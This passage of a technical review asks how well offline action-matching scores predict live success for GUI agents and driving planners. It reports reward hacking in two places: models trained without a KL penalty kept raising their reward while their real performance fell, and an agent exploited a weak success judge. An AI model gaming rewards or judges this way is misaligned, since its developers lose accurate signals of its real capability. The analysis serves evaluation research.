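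This method still counts valid alternatives, such as sorting by price, as misses, and a miss now ends the session. It also doesn't test whether the agent can recover from mistakes, since the history never contains any. The actions in the history all match the person's, so the main difference from an ordinary recorded test is the reasoning that goes with them.

Lu and colleagues used AndroidControl's recordings for this test and compared the scores with live success on AndroidWorld. They reported an R² of 0.934, compared with 0.470 for ordinary step accuracy in AndroidControl's high setting and 0.398 for step accuracy on another collection, GUI Odyssey.

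The advantage is probably real, but 0.934 is hard to reproduce from the published scores. The table shows the nine models for which the paper gives all three scores. The last five rows show one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after different kinds of training.

| Model | Step accuracy, high setting (%) | Semi-online score | Live task success, AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4 | 5.3 | 17.4 |
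| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Trained by imitation | 56.1 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Trained by trial and error, person's history | 59.0 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Trained by trial and error, own history | 66.8 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| UI-S1-7B (imitation, then own history) | 68.2 | 24.4 | 34.0 |

For these nine, R² with live success is 0.71 for the semi-online score and 0.50 for step accuracy. The paper's main results include two more entries with a semi-online score but no separate step accuracy, and adding them lowers the semi-online R² to 0.57. Most of that drop comes from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which completes 31.5% of live tasks but has a semi-online score of only 14.0. Also adding three models with 3 or 32 billion parameters from a separate comparison in the paper raises R² to 0.77. That is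 still well below the published 0.934, so the published figure appears to come from a selection of models.

The semi-online score succeeds most clearly in comparing AgentCPM-GUI-8B with UI-S1-7B. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matches slightly more steps on the ordinary recorded test but completes fewer than half as many live tasks. With 116 tasks, that live gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The semi-online test correctly ranks UI-S1-7B higher, by a wide margin.

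Two of the best models in the table, however, were trained under almost the same conditions as the test. Their training used recordings, kept each model's own history and rewarded long runs of matching actions. This could raise their semi-online scores more than their live success, although their live success also improved greatly.

Lu and colleagues also published both scores for 30 versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, which differed in the amount of training data and in how training continued after a mismatch. Live success ranged from 19.7% to 34.5% across these versions, and the R² between the two scores was 0.76. Semi-online evaluation may therefore work well for choosing between training methods for one model, even if it is less reliable for comparing models from different developers.

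The semi-online test differs from step accuracy in two ways, and either or both could explain why its score predicts live success better. It keeps the agent's own history, and it stops at the first mismatch, which favors agents that get through whole sessions. A fairer comparison would include ordinary offline task success, which also requires a whole session to match but uses the person's history. If offline task success predicted live success just as well, keeping the agent's own history would matter little.

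### A second study with six models

Qu and colleagues developed a similar semi-online test in GUIEvalKit, their software for scoring phone agents. They compared its scores with live success on AndroidWorld for the six models whose results appear in the first section. The semi-online score had an R² of 0.62 with live success, compared with 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy. Spearman's correlation with live success was 0.77 for the semi-online score and 0.66 for step accuracy.

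An R² of 0.62 looks disappointing beside 0.934, but the two studies didn't run the same test.

| | Lu and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a mismatch | The session ends | The person's action goes into the history and the session continues |
| Score | Average of progress and whole-session success | Share of single steps that match |
| Recordings | AndroidControl | Average over five collections, two of them from Chinese apps |
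| R² with AndroidWorld, semi-online | 0.934 | 0.62 |
| R² with AndroidWorld, ordinary step accuracy | 0.470 | 0.48 |

Qu and colleagues' version is closer to ordinary step accuracy, because an early mistake lowers the score no more than a late one. It changes only the history, and only after steps the agent got right. They also calculated a progress score over whole sessions, which is more like Lu and colleagues' score, but its R² was lower, at 0.54.

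Six models are also too few to estimate a correlation well. An approximate 95% interval for the R² of 0.62 runs from zero to about 0.95. This range includes Lu and colleagues' result, and it doesn't rule out that the semi-online score is no better than step accuracy.

The choice of models matters just as much. Without the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, the semi-online score loses its advantage, with an R² of 0.65 against 0.67 for ordinary step accuracy. The paper also gives two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.7 in the correlation calculation and 54.8 elsewhere. Using the lower figure reduces the semi-online score's R² for all six models from 0.62 to 0.54.

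That discrepancy affects the ranking too. Ordinary step accuracy puts four of the fifteen pairs in the wrong order, and the semi-online score puts three in the wrong order. The semi-online score corrects the order of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the pair with the 39-point live gap, but it would not do so with the lower figure for the Thinking model.

For these reasons, the second study is weak evidence in the same direction as the first, not a failed replication. A proper replication would run Lu and colleagues' version of the test on a larger set of models that neither team had trained. Qu and colleagues describe their score as an approximation, not a substitute for live evaluation.

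They do provide better evidence that the history affects an agent's choices. They replaced varying shares of the person's steps in GUI-Owl-7B's history with correct steps from the model's own earlier attempts. The more of its own steps the history contained, the more often the model's next action matched the recording, and recent steps helped more than older ones. Across the eight models they tested, switching to semi-online evaluation raised average step accuracy by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so an ordinary recorded test understates some models' accuracy more than others'.

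### Models that reason before acting

Matching recorded actions may also be biased against models that reason at length, and semi-online evaluation doesn't remove this possible bias. Qu and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B matched 55.0% of steps on average, compared with 60.4% for the version that answers directly. Using the models' own histories raised the scores to 57.4% and 62.8%, but the gap remained 5.4 percentage points.

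When the researchers sampled many answers to the same step, reasoning made the models' choices more varied. It helped on steps they usually got wrong but made them less consistent on steps they usually got right. A recorded test that takes a single answer penalises this variation. When the researchers allowed eight attempts and counted a step as correct if any matched, the reasoning models scored higher.

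A live agent doesn't get eight attempts at every step, but it can often try something else if its first action has no effect. Some of the varied choices may also be valid alternatives to the recorded action. In the six-model comparison, the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B matched fewer recorded steps than the larger Qwen3-VL-8B model that answers directly, but it completed more live tasks (52.0% versus 47.6%). With only 116 tasks, the 4.4-point lead could be luck, so the result needs more testing.

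### Why live scores can be both higher and lower than offline scores

*UItron* reports that agents did better live than on recorded tests, while Lu and colleagues warn that agents with good scores on recorded tests often fail live. Both can be right because they refer to different recorded-test scores.

The UItron team wrote 109 tasks for popular Chinese apps and recorded a person doing each one, for a total of 545 steps. They could run only 86 of the tasks live because some apps had login problems. No user took part in the live attempts, and GPT-4o judged whether each one had succeeded.

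| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Offline task success (%) | Live task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

Live success is four to ten points higher than offline task success, but 30 to 39 points lower than step accuracy. Offline task success is lower than step accuracy mostly because every step in a task has to match. The tasks average five steps, and an agent that matches 77.4% of steps independently would match all five about 28% of the time (0.774⁵), close to UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 29.3%.

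The UItron paper attributes the higher live scores to the agents' freedom to explore and to go back after a mistake. Live tests also accept valid alternatives to the recorded actions, which probably raises scores too. In the MobiBench comparison, accepting such alternatives roughly doubled M3A's score without letting it recover from mistakes.

The size of the live advantage is uncertain. The live test leaves out tasks with login problems, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The two UItron models also had extra training by trial and error before the live test but not before the recorded one. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had no such difference in training and still scored 9.6 points higher live.

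AgentCPM-GUI-8B fits the same pattern. It matches 69.2% of steps on AndroidControl, where tasks average 5.5 steps. If its misses were independent, it would match every step in about 13% of sessions. It matched 10.6% of whole sessions in the semi-online test and completed 16.4% of tasks on AndroidWorld. Its live score is far below its step accuracy but slightly above both whole-session figures, although AndroidWorld's tasks are different and usually longer.

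This arithmetic explains why live success is lower than step accuracy, but not why UI-S1-7B completes twice as many live tasks as AgentCPM-GUI-8B with almost the same step accuracy. Training on its own history probably helped UI-S1-7B. AgentCPM-GUI-8B's high step accuracy may also come partly from familiarity with particular recordings. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it matched 91.3% of steps in CAGUI, a collection from Chinese apps, almost 17 percentage points above the next-best model. It matched 54.3% in HyperTrack, their own collection from Chinese apps, which was the lowest score of any model tested.

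## Desktop agents and reinforcement learning: when offline scores track success

The published result most favourable to recorded tests comes from desktop computers, where step accuracy closely tracked live success across a small group of models. A separate study trained phone and web agents by rewarding them for matching recorded actions, then checked whether the gains carried over to live tasks.

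### AgentNetBench

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its partners built *OpenCUA* around 22,625 tasks that people recorded on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The tasks average 18.6 steps, more than twice the average in Mind2Web. The team held back 100 tasks, 61 from Windows and 39 from macOS, as a recorded test called AgentNetBench. To choose them, it grouped the tasks by topic and picked typical ones from each group. It then removed redundant actions by hand and listed several accepted actions for each step.

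The rule for a match depends on the action:

- A click or drag must land inside a box around the target.
- A scroll must start inside the box and go in the recorded direction.
- Typed text must be close to the recorded text, judged by how many characters would have to change.
- Single keys and keyboard shortcuts must be identical.
- The agent must declare the task finished at exactly the right step, neither early nor late.

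Clicks make up about two thirds of the recorded actions, so the average score mostly shows whether an agent clicks in the right places.

### The relation with live success

*OpenCUA* reports that step accuracy on this test and live success under a limit of 15 steps follow a power law:

live task success = c × (step accuracy)ᵏ

where c and k are constants fitted to the data. The live benchmark behind its comparison of rankings is OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of a set of 369 tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer. A program checks the result of each task, and no user takes part. The paper's tables give both scores for five models.

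| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Live, 15 steps (%) | Live, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 | 34.8 |

The Pearson correlation at 15 steps is 0.96, and nine of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both measures. This correlation is stronger than in any of the phone or website comparisons, but it depends heavily on the gap between the two Qwen models, which almost never succeed live, and the other three. A power law fitted to these five models has an exponent of about 13. It predicts 42% live success for OpenCUA-32B, which achieved 29.7%, and 16% for OpenAI CUA, which achieved 26.0%. Above a step accuracy of about 85%, it predicts success rates above 100%. The curve describes the difference between weak and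 capable agents better than the differences among capable ones.

The offline and live rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. Both gaps between them are small enough to be luck, but there are two plausible reasons for the reversal. First, OpenCUA-7B was trained on the same collection that supplied the offline test, which the paper acknowledges raises the OpenCUA models' scores. Second, OpenAI CUA ended 80.0% of the recorded tasks at the right step, against 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Stopping accounts for only about 8% of the recorded actions, so this lead barely affects the offline average, but stopping too early can make a live task fail.

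The operating system matters too. AgentNetBench contains no Ubuntu tasks, while OSWorld-Verified runs only on Ubuntu. Models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, while those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on AgentNetBench and on WindowsAgentArena, a live Windows test. AgentNetBench and OSWorld disagreed mainly because they covered different systems, and a recorded test on Ubuntu might have agreed with OSWorld.

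### Longer step limits

The team expected the two scores to agree under a short step limit because an agent then has little chance to notice and undo its mistakes. A short limit also favours short tasks. OpenCUA-7B's successful runs averaged about seven steps under the 15-step limit, although most of the benchmark's tasks need more than 15, according to the paper.

At 100 steps, the correlation across the five models is 0.95, almost the same as at 15, but it still depends mostly on the two Qwen models. Among the other three, the single inversion gets larger, as OpenAI CUA's lead over OpenCUA-7B grows from 1.7 points to 4.8, but three models are too few to show whether this is a pattern.

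Better evidence is that some agents gain more than others from extra steps. Claude 4 Sonnet completes 31.2% of tasks in 15 steps and OpenCUA-32B completes 29.7%. With 50 steps, they complete 43.9% and 34.1%. In XLANG Lab's longer table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are 2.6 points apart at 15 steps and 8.5 points apart at 50. An agent's step accuracy on recordings doesn't change with the live step limit, so a score that accurately predicted the gaps at 15 steps could not also predict the larger gaps at 50.

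Current agents are also far more capable than those in this comparison. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, above the 72.4% that people scored on the original OSWorld. The successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists a default limit of 500 steps. Agents make about 318 tool calls per task, and the best configuration reported in *Desktop-Delta Bench* completes 20.6% of the tasks.

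An agent that never recovered from a mistake would have to get 99.5% of its steps right to finish 20.6% of 318-step tasks. At 99.0%, it would finish about 4%. A test based on recorded actions would need almost perfect labels to tell those two agents apart. *Desktop-Delta Bench* lists forgotten constraints and skipped checks among the failures on OSWorld 2.0. These are also hard to see when each step starts from a correct recorded history.

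Agents can also complete some tasks without the mouse. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 15% of tasks in the original OSWorld need only a terminal, and that an agent could complete another 30% by replacing much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. A list of alternative clicks wouldn't include these solutions.

Live benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested two small models, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B and EvoCUA-8B, which score 52.3% and 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified. On *OpenComputer*'s own live tasks, the ranking reversed, with GUI-OWL-1.5-8B scoring 5.7% and EvoCUA-8B scoring 10.9%. A recorded test that predicted OSWorld-Verified scores perfectly would therefore have ranked these two models incorrectly for *OpenComputer*.

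### Rewarding a match with the recording

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, used step matching to train agents as well as to test them. They started from four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained each in two stages. The first stage was imitation, on 81,000 recorded steps with written reasoning added. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Each attempt worked as follows:

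1. The model sees a recorded screen, the goal and the person's earlier actions.
2. It proposes eight answers, each containing some reasoning and an action.
3. A program compares each action with the recorded one and gives most of the reward for a match, plus a small part for correct formatting.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The program never carries out the actions, so training needs no live phone or browser. But the reward is only partly verifiable, because an action that differs from the recorded one may also be valid.

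Suppose again that people split 60 to 40 between two equally good buttons. A model that splits the same way matches the recorded person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it learns to always press the more popular button, it matches 60% of the time. Its reward has gone up, but it is no better at the task. It also no longer tries the other button, which might have helped when the popular one didn't respond.

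### When matching guarantees live success

Yang and colleagues proved a lower limit on live success that allows for valid alternatives:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

J is the live success rate and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action in a recorded situation, and V is the average probability that it takes some other valid action there. C measures distribution shift as the largest ratio of a situation's frequency among those the agent reaches at a given step to its frequency in the recordings.

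The argument has four steps:

1. In the recorded situations, the agent takes an invalid action with probability 1 − M − V.
2. No situation is more than C times as common live as in the recordings, so at any live step the chance of an invalid action is at most C × (1 − M − V).
3. Over H steps, the chance of at least one invalid action is at most H times that.
4. The theorem assumes that every failed task contains at least one invalid action, so the chance of failure can't be higher.

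In the earlier example with eight-step tasks, Agent A matches the person 57% of the time and takes another valid action 38% of the time. If C is 1, its lowest possible value, Agent A succeeds at least 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 60% of the time. Agent B matches 90% of the time and takes no other valid actions, so its guaranteed minimum is 20%. The older bound counted every mismatch as an error, so it couldn't guarantee Agent A a success rate above zero. The new bound ranks the agents correctly, but only because it includes V, which a recorded test doesn't measure.

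In practice C is well above 1. If a payment page appears only at the last of eight steps, it makes up an eighth of the recorded situations but all of the agent's situations at step eight, so C is at least 8 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the person. Agent A then no longer has a guarantee. The fourth step of the argument is also doubtful when the step limit is short, because an agent can choose valid but slow actions and run out of steps. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the two scores differ than for predicting a success rate. The scores should agree best when the models being compared have similar values of C and similar values of V.

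### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can change both quantities. The model may drift toward screens that are rare in the recordings, or shift its choices from valid alternatives to the recorded action. Yang and colleagues limited this with a penalty based on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a))

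The sum runs over the possible actions, π(a) is the trained model's probability of action a, and π₀(a) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. If a model's probabilities of choosing each of two buttons change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.02. If they change to 99% and 1%, it is 0.46. Training subtracts a small multiple of the divergence from the quantity it maximises, so a large change is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by more than the amount subtracted.

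The paper proves that if the divergence is at most ε in every situation, then

C(trained model) ≤ C(starting model) + H × √(2ε) ÷ ρ

where ρ is the share of the recordings taken up by the rarest situation. A similar limit applies to V. These results support the idea that staying close to the starting model limits the shift, but the numbers are far too loose to be a practical guarantee. With 20 steps, a divergence of 0.01 and a situation that appears once in 40,000 recorded steps, the formula lets C rise by about 113,000. Training also applies the penalty only on recorded screens, whereas the proof needs the limit to hold everywhere. Whether the penalty helps is therefore a question for experiments.

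### Offline and live gains with and without the penalty

Yang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with and without the penalty, starting from the same point each time. They saved copies of the models during training and scored each copy on AndroidControl's high setting, which gives the agent only the overall goal, and on live AndroidWorld tasks.

The reward rose similarly with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the models eventually got worse on both tests while their reward kept rising, and their choices became much less varied.

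| Training | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.53 |

The correlations are between the offline and live scores of the saved copies. The published p-values imply about 14 copies in each row, and the intervals are calculated from that number. The intervals overlap, and a difference this large between the two Pearson correlations would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because copies from the same training run resemble each other. The result fits the theory, but it needs repeating with more runs.

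The results for the final 3-billion-parameter models give similarly tentative support. The model with the penalty matched 55.8% of the phone steps and completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld tasks. The model without it matched 49.8% and completed 21.7%, a difference of about four live tasks. With penalties 10 and 50 times as strong, live success fell to 21.7% and 20.0%. On web recordings, the model without the penalty scored slightly higher, at 43.8% against 42.7%.

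Yang and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without getting better at the task. The drop on AndroidControl, a separate recorded test, suggests that the models were also overfitting to their training steps, which the reward did not reveal. If they had only learned to prefer the recorded person's habits, they should have kept their scores on other recordings.

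### Live results after training

With the penalty in place, all four models improved on the recordings and on three live tests without a user: AndroidWorld, WebArena-Lite-v2 (locally hosted websites) and Online-Mind2Web (real websites). Each cell shows the percentage score before and after both stages of training.

| Parameters | Step accuracy, phones | AndroidWorld | WebArena-Lite-v2 | Online-Mind2Web |
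|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 36.4 → 57.3 | 3.5 → 25.2 | 0.8 → 16.7 | 4.8 → 21.3 |
| 7 billion | 46.5 → 59.3 | 7.8 → 29.6 | 4.9 → 22.6 | 15.8 → 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 49.3 → 62.3 | 27.0 → 42.6 | 11.9 → 24.4 | 21.7 → 25.7 |
| 8 billion | 54.8 → 64.3 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 15.3 → 26.6 | 19.3 → 28.0 |

The first two rows are Qwen2.5 models and the others are newer Qwen3 models. Most of the live gains are too large to be luck, but the four-point gain on Online-Mind2Web could be. That column averages the results of two automatic judges, whose success rates differ widely. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.3% with one judge and 36.7% with the other, though it improved by eight or nine points with both.

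Reinforcement learning contributed much of the improvement. In a separate breakdown for the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation raised AndroidWorld success from 3.5% to 13.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 25.2%. Rewarding an agent for matching recorded actions can therefore improve its live success. However, all three live tests were limited to 15 to 30 steps, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take hundreds.

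### Ranking finished models and training new ones

The paper's tables also compare finished models from several developers. They list step accuracy on AndroidControl and task success on AndroidWorld for 13 single-model agents. The AndroidControl scores use a version of the test with corrected labels; Yang and colleagues found wrong action types or coordinates in roughly 20% of the original. The Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.87, and in 11 of the 78 pairs of agents, the one with higher step accuracy has lower AndroidWorld success.

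Seven of those inversions involve the two lower-scoring GUI-Libra models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all seven, the GUI-Libra model scores higher on the recordings and a general-purpose Qwen model scores higher live, as expected if training on matches had inflated the offline score. A straight line fitted to the nine models from outside the project predicts live scores of 33% and 35% for these two, but they scored 25.2% and 29.6%. The other two GUI-Libra models did slightly better live than the line predicts, so training on matches with the penalty did not consistently disrupt the relation between offline and live scores.

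The unpenalised runs show how offline scores can stop tracking live success. A score can rank finished models well because the habits that raise it, such as reading the screen correctly, also help in live tasks. Once training rewards the score, it favours anything that raises it, including copying one person's preference between two good buttons or memorising the training steps. A high correlation across existing models therefore doesn't show that training a particular model to score higher will make it better. Developers who train this way need to test saved copies on live tasks from time to time, because the reward can keep rising after the agent has started to get worse.

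Developers also need live tests when choosing what to train. When Yang and colleagues trained and ran their 3-billion-parameter model without written reasoning, its step accuracy on web recordings rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%, so a developer who looked only at those recordings would have dropped the reasoning. But its accuracy on phone recordings fell by seven points, and its success rate on live AndroidWorld tasks fell from 25.2% to 12.2%.

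An agent can also practise on live tasks and be rewarded for finishing them. *OpAgent* (2026) favours this approach for websites, arguing that recordings can't capture how real pages change and respond to an agent's actions. An agent trained this way may learn to exploit whatever judges its success, as the OpenWebRL agent did with a weak judge. Yang and colleagues avoided live training because of its cost and left the comparison to future work.

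## Self-driving cars and robots: the comparison where actions are physical

Live tests are even harder to run when an agent moves a car or a robot arm. A failed attempt can damage an object or leave a robot somewhere its original plan no longer works, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Researchers in both fields have therefore relied heavily on recordings. Because the actions are continuous, they usually score an agent by how far its action is from the recorded one. Several teams have checked how well these scores predict live performance.

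Almost none of the tests involve a user. The simulated cars have no passengers, and the robots follow fixed instructions, with no one to answer a question or change the request.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Driving researchers call a test on recordings "open-loop" and a live test "closed-loop". *NuPlan* (2021) defines both for planners, the programs that choose a car's path. In the open-loop test, the planner sees a recorded situation and proposes a path for the next few seconds. A program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The car continues along the human's route regardless of the proposal.

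In the closed-loop test, a controller steers the car along the proposed path, and the planner's next decision starts from wherever the car ends up. The test is nearly always run in a simulator. The other cars can repeat their recorded movements (a "non-reactive" test) or respond to the tested car (a "reactive" one). Non-reactive traffic causes artificial crashes. For example, if the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it.

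The usual open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the planned and recorded positions:

average displacement error = (1 ÷ T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₜ is the car's planned position at time t, pₜ is the human driver's position at that time, and T is the number of time points compared. Final displacement error uses only the last position. Suppose a planner chooses the free lane next to the driver's, 3.5 metres away, and keeps the same speed. Its average error is about 3.5 metres, although the path is safe. Another planner stays in the driver's lane but drifts half a metre to the side and clips a cyclist, with an error of at most 0.5 metres.

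### Steering error across 45 models

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The models differed in their training data, network depth and training method. The recorded driver was an expert program with exact information about the map and traffic, so the study tests agreement with a program rather than a person. That program also supplied the throttle and brake values, so the models controlled only the steering.

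For the live test, each model attempted 25 trips in an unfamiliar town and in new weather. The researchers correlated success rates with several offline scores. They left out the half of the models with the worst offline scores because they mainly wanted to tell good models apart. The table lists the absolute value of each correlation.

| Offline score | Correlation with live success |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
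| Squared steering error, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error, forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Errors in choosing left, straight or right, forward camera | 0.65 |
| Share of moments with a large relative error, forward camera | 0.64 |

Squared error on the forward camera's images accounts for only about 15% of the variation in live success (0.39²). Adding the side cameras raises this to about 59%. These cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car would see after turning off course. The disturbances have a similar effect, because the recorded driver has to correct them. Both changes bring the recordings closer to the situations that a model's own driving produces. The higher correlations are good evidence that distribution shift was a large part of the problem.

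The scoring rule also matters. Absolute error correlated better with success than squared error, which gives most of the weight to a few large differences. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help.

A driving model can have a low average prediction error and still make a mistake that causes a crash. Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. The first model made a large prediction error during a turn, but the error was too brief to affect the average much.

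The team also applied its offline scores to real dashboard videos, using three existing networks that predict whether a driver will accelerate, brake or turn. Their overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%. The networks were almost equally accurate on straight driving, at 90.0% to 90.4%, but ranged from 32.4% to 50.7% on turns. Averaging over all moments therefore hides most of the difference between them. The team couldn't test these networks live, so it is unknown whether better predictions on turns would have meant better driving.

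The simulator results also have limits. With 25 trips per evaluation, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The comparison also includes the same models at several stages of training, so the data points are not independent. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) revisits the question, arguing that earlier comparisons rarely went beyond simplistic settings.

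### Better driving with worse predictions

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the two kinds of score gave opposite results. The tests used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. It gives planners a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so mistakes in recognising objects don't affect the scores.

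Both scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on how much the planned position and heading differ from the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and the time left before a possible collision. It usually drops to zero for a scenario if the car causes a crash. The table shows results for 1,118 scenarios. In the closed-loop test, other traffic reacts to the car.

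| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |

Spearman's correlation for these six planners is −0.77, and 12 of the 15 pairs are ranking inversions. Six planners are too few to establish a general negative relation, since unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in ten. But with more than 1,000 scenarios, the large gaps between individual planners can't be due to chance.

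PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives no information about other traffic. This small network's only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. These are often enough to predict a human's path, because people mostly follow their lane at a steady speed. In closed-loop tests, the network's small errors build up, and in one example the car leaves the road.

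IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, dates from 2000. It follows the centre of a lane, speeds up toward a target speed and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It may choose a different lane from the human, which sharply lowers its open-loop score but does no harm on the road. When Dauner and colleagues cut its maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

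PDM-Closed builds on IDM. It generates 15 possible paths with different speeds and lane positions, simulates each one and picks the best. The researchers then made a hybrid that drives in exactly the same way but has an open-loop score of 84 instead of 42. It adds a learned network that adjusts the last six seconds of the planned path to look more like human driving. These adjustments raise the open-loop score, which covers all eight seconds of the path, but don't affect the driving, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two. When the network adjusted the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

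The hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores. Its open-loop gain came entirely from a part of the plan that did not affect the driving. Dauner and colleagues advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner and suggest that any test of human-like driving should cover only about the first two seconds.

The closed-loop score isn't a perfect standard either. When the simulated car followed the recorded human's path, it scored only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. This doesn't mean PDM-Closed drives better than people, because the controller sometimes drifted from the human's path, and PDM-Closed chooses among its options with a formula very similar to the one the test uses for scoring.

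The simulated traffic may also favour IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which found the same split between learned and rule-based planners, points out that a model similar to IDM controls the other cars in the reactive test. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because IDM also beat all four learned planners when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. In that test, though, it led PlanCNN by only three points and the others by 17 or more.

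### What NAVSIM scores

NAVSIM, which Dauner and others introduced in 2024, uses recorded driving in another way. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, describe how the test works:

1. The planner sees a recorded scene and proposes a path.
2. A simulator drives the car along that path for four seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements.
3. A program scores the result for safety, progress and comfort.

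score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each part of the score is between 0 and 1. A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and 1 for every other part scores 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. A plan that takes the car off the road scores 0.

NAVSIM's scoring formula doesn't include distance from the human driver's path, so a safe lane change that the human didn't make can still score well. NAVSIM is therefore not an action-matching test, although researchers often call it open-loop. It isn't quite a live evaluation either, because the planner makes only one decision and never has to respond to the result. Guan and colleagues treat this kind of non-reactive simulation as a separate category.

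### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that completes 80% of a route but hits another vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. Eight driving systems had complete results on both tests.

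| System | NAVSIM composite | NAVSIM collision avoidance | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
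| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Spearman's correlation between the NAVSIM composite score and the Bench2Drive driving score is 0.90, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.0. Three of the 28 pairs of systems rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. DriveSuprim beats SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but loses to it on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive does the same against both Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Bench2Drive scores can differ by about five points between runs of the same system, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

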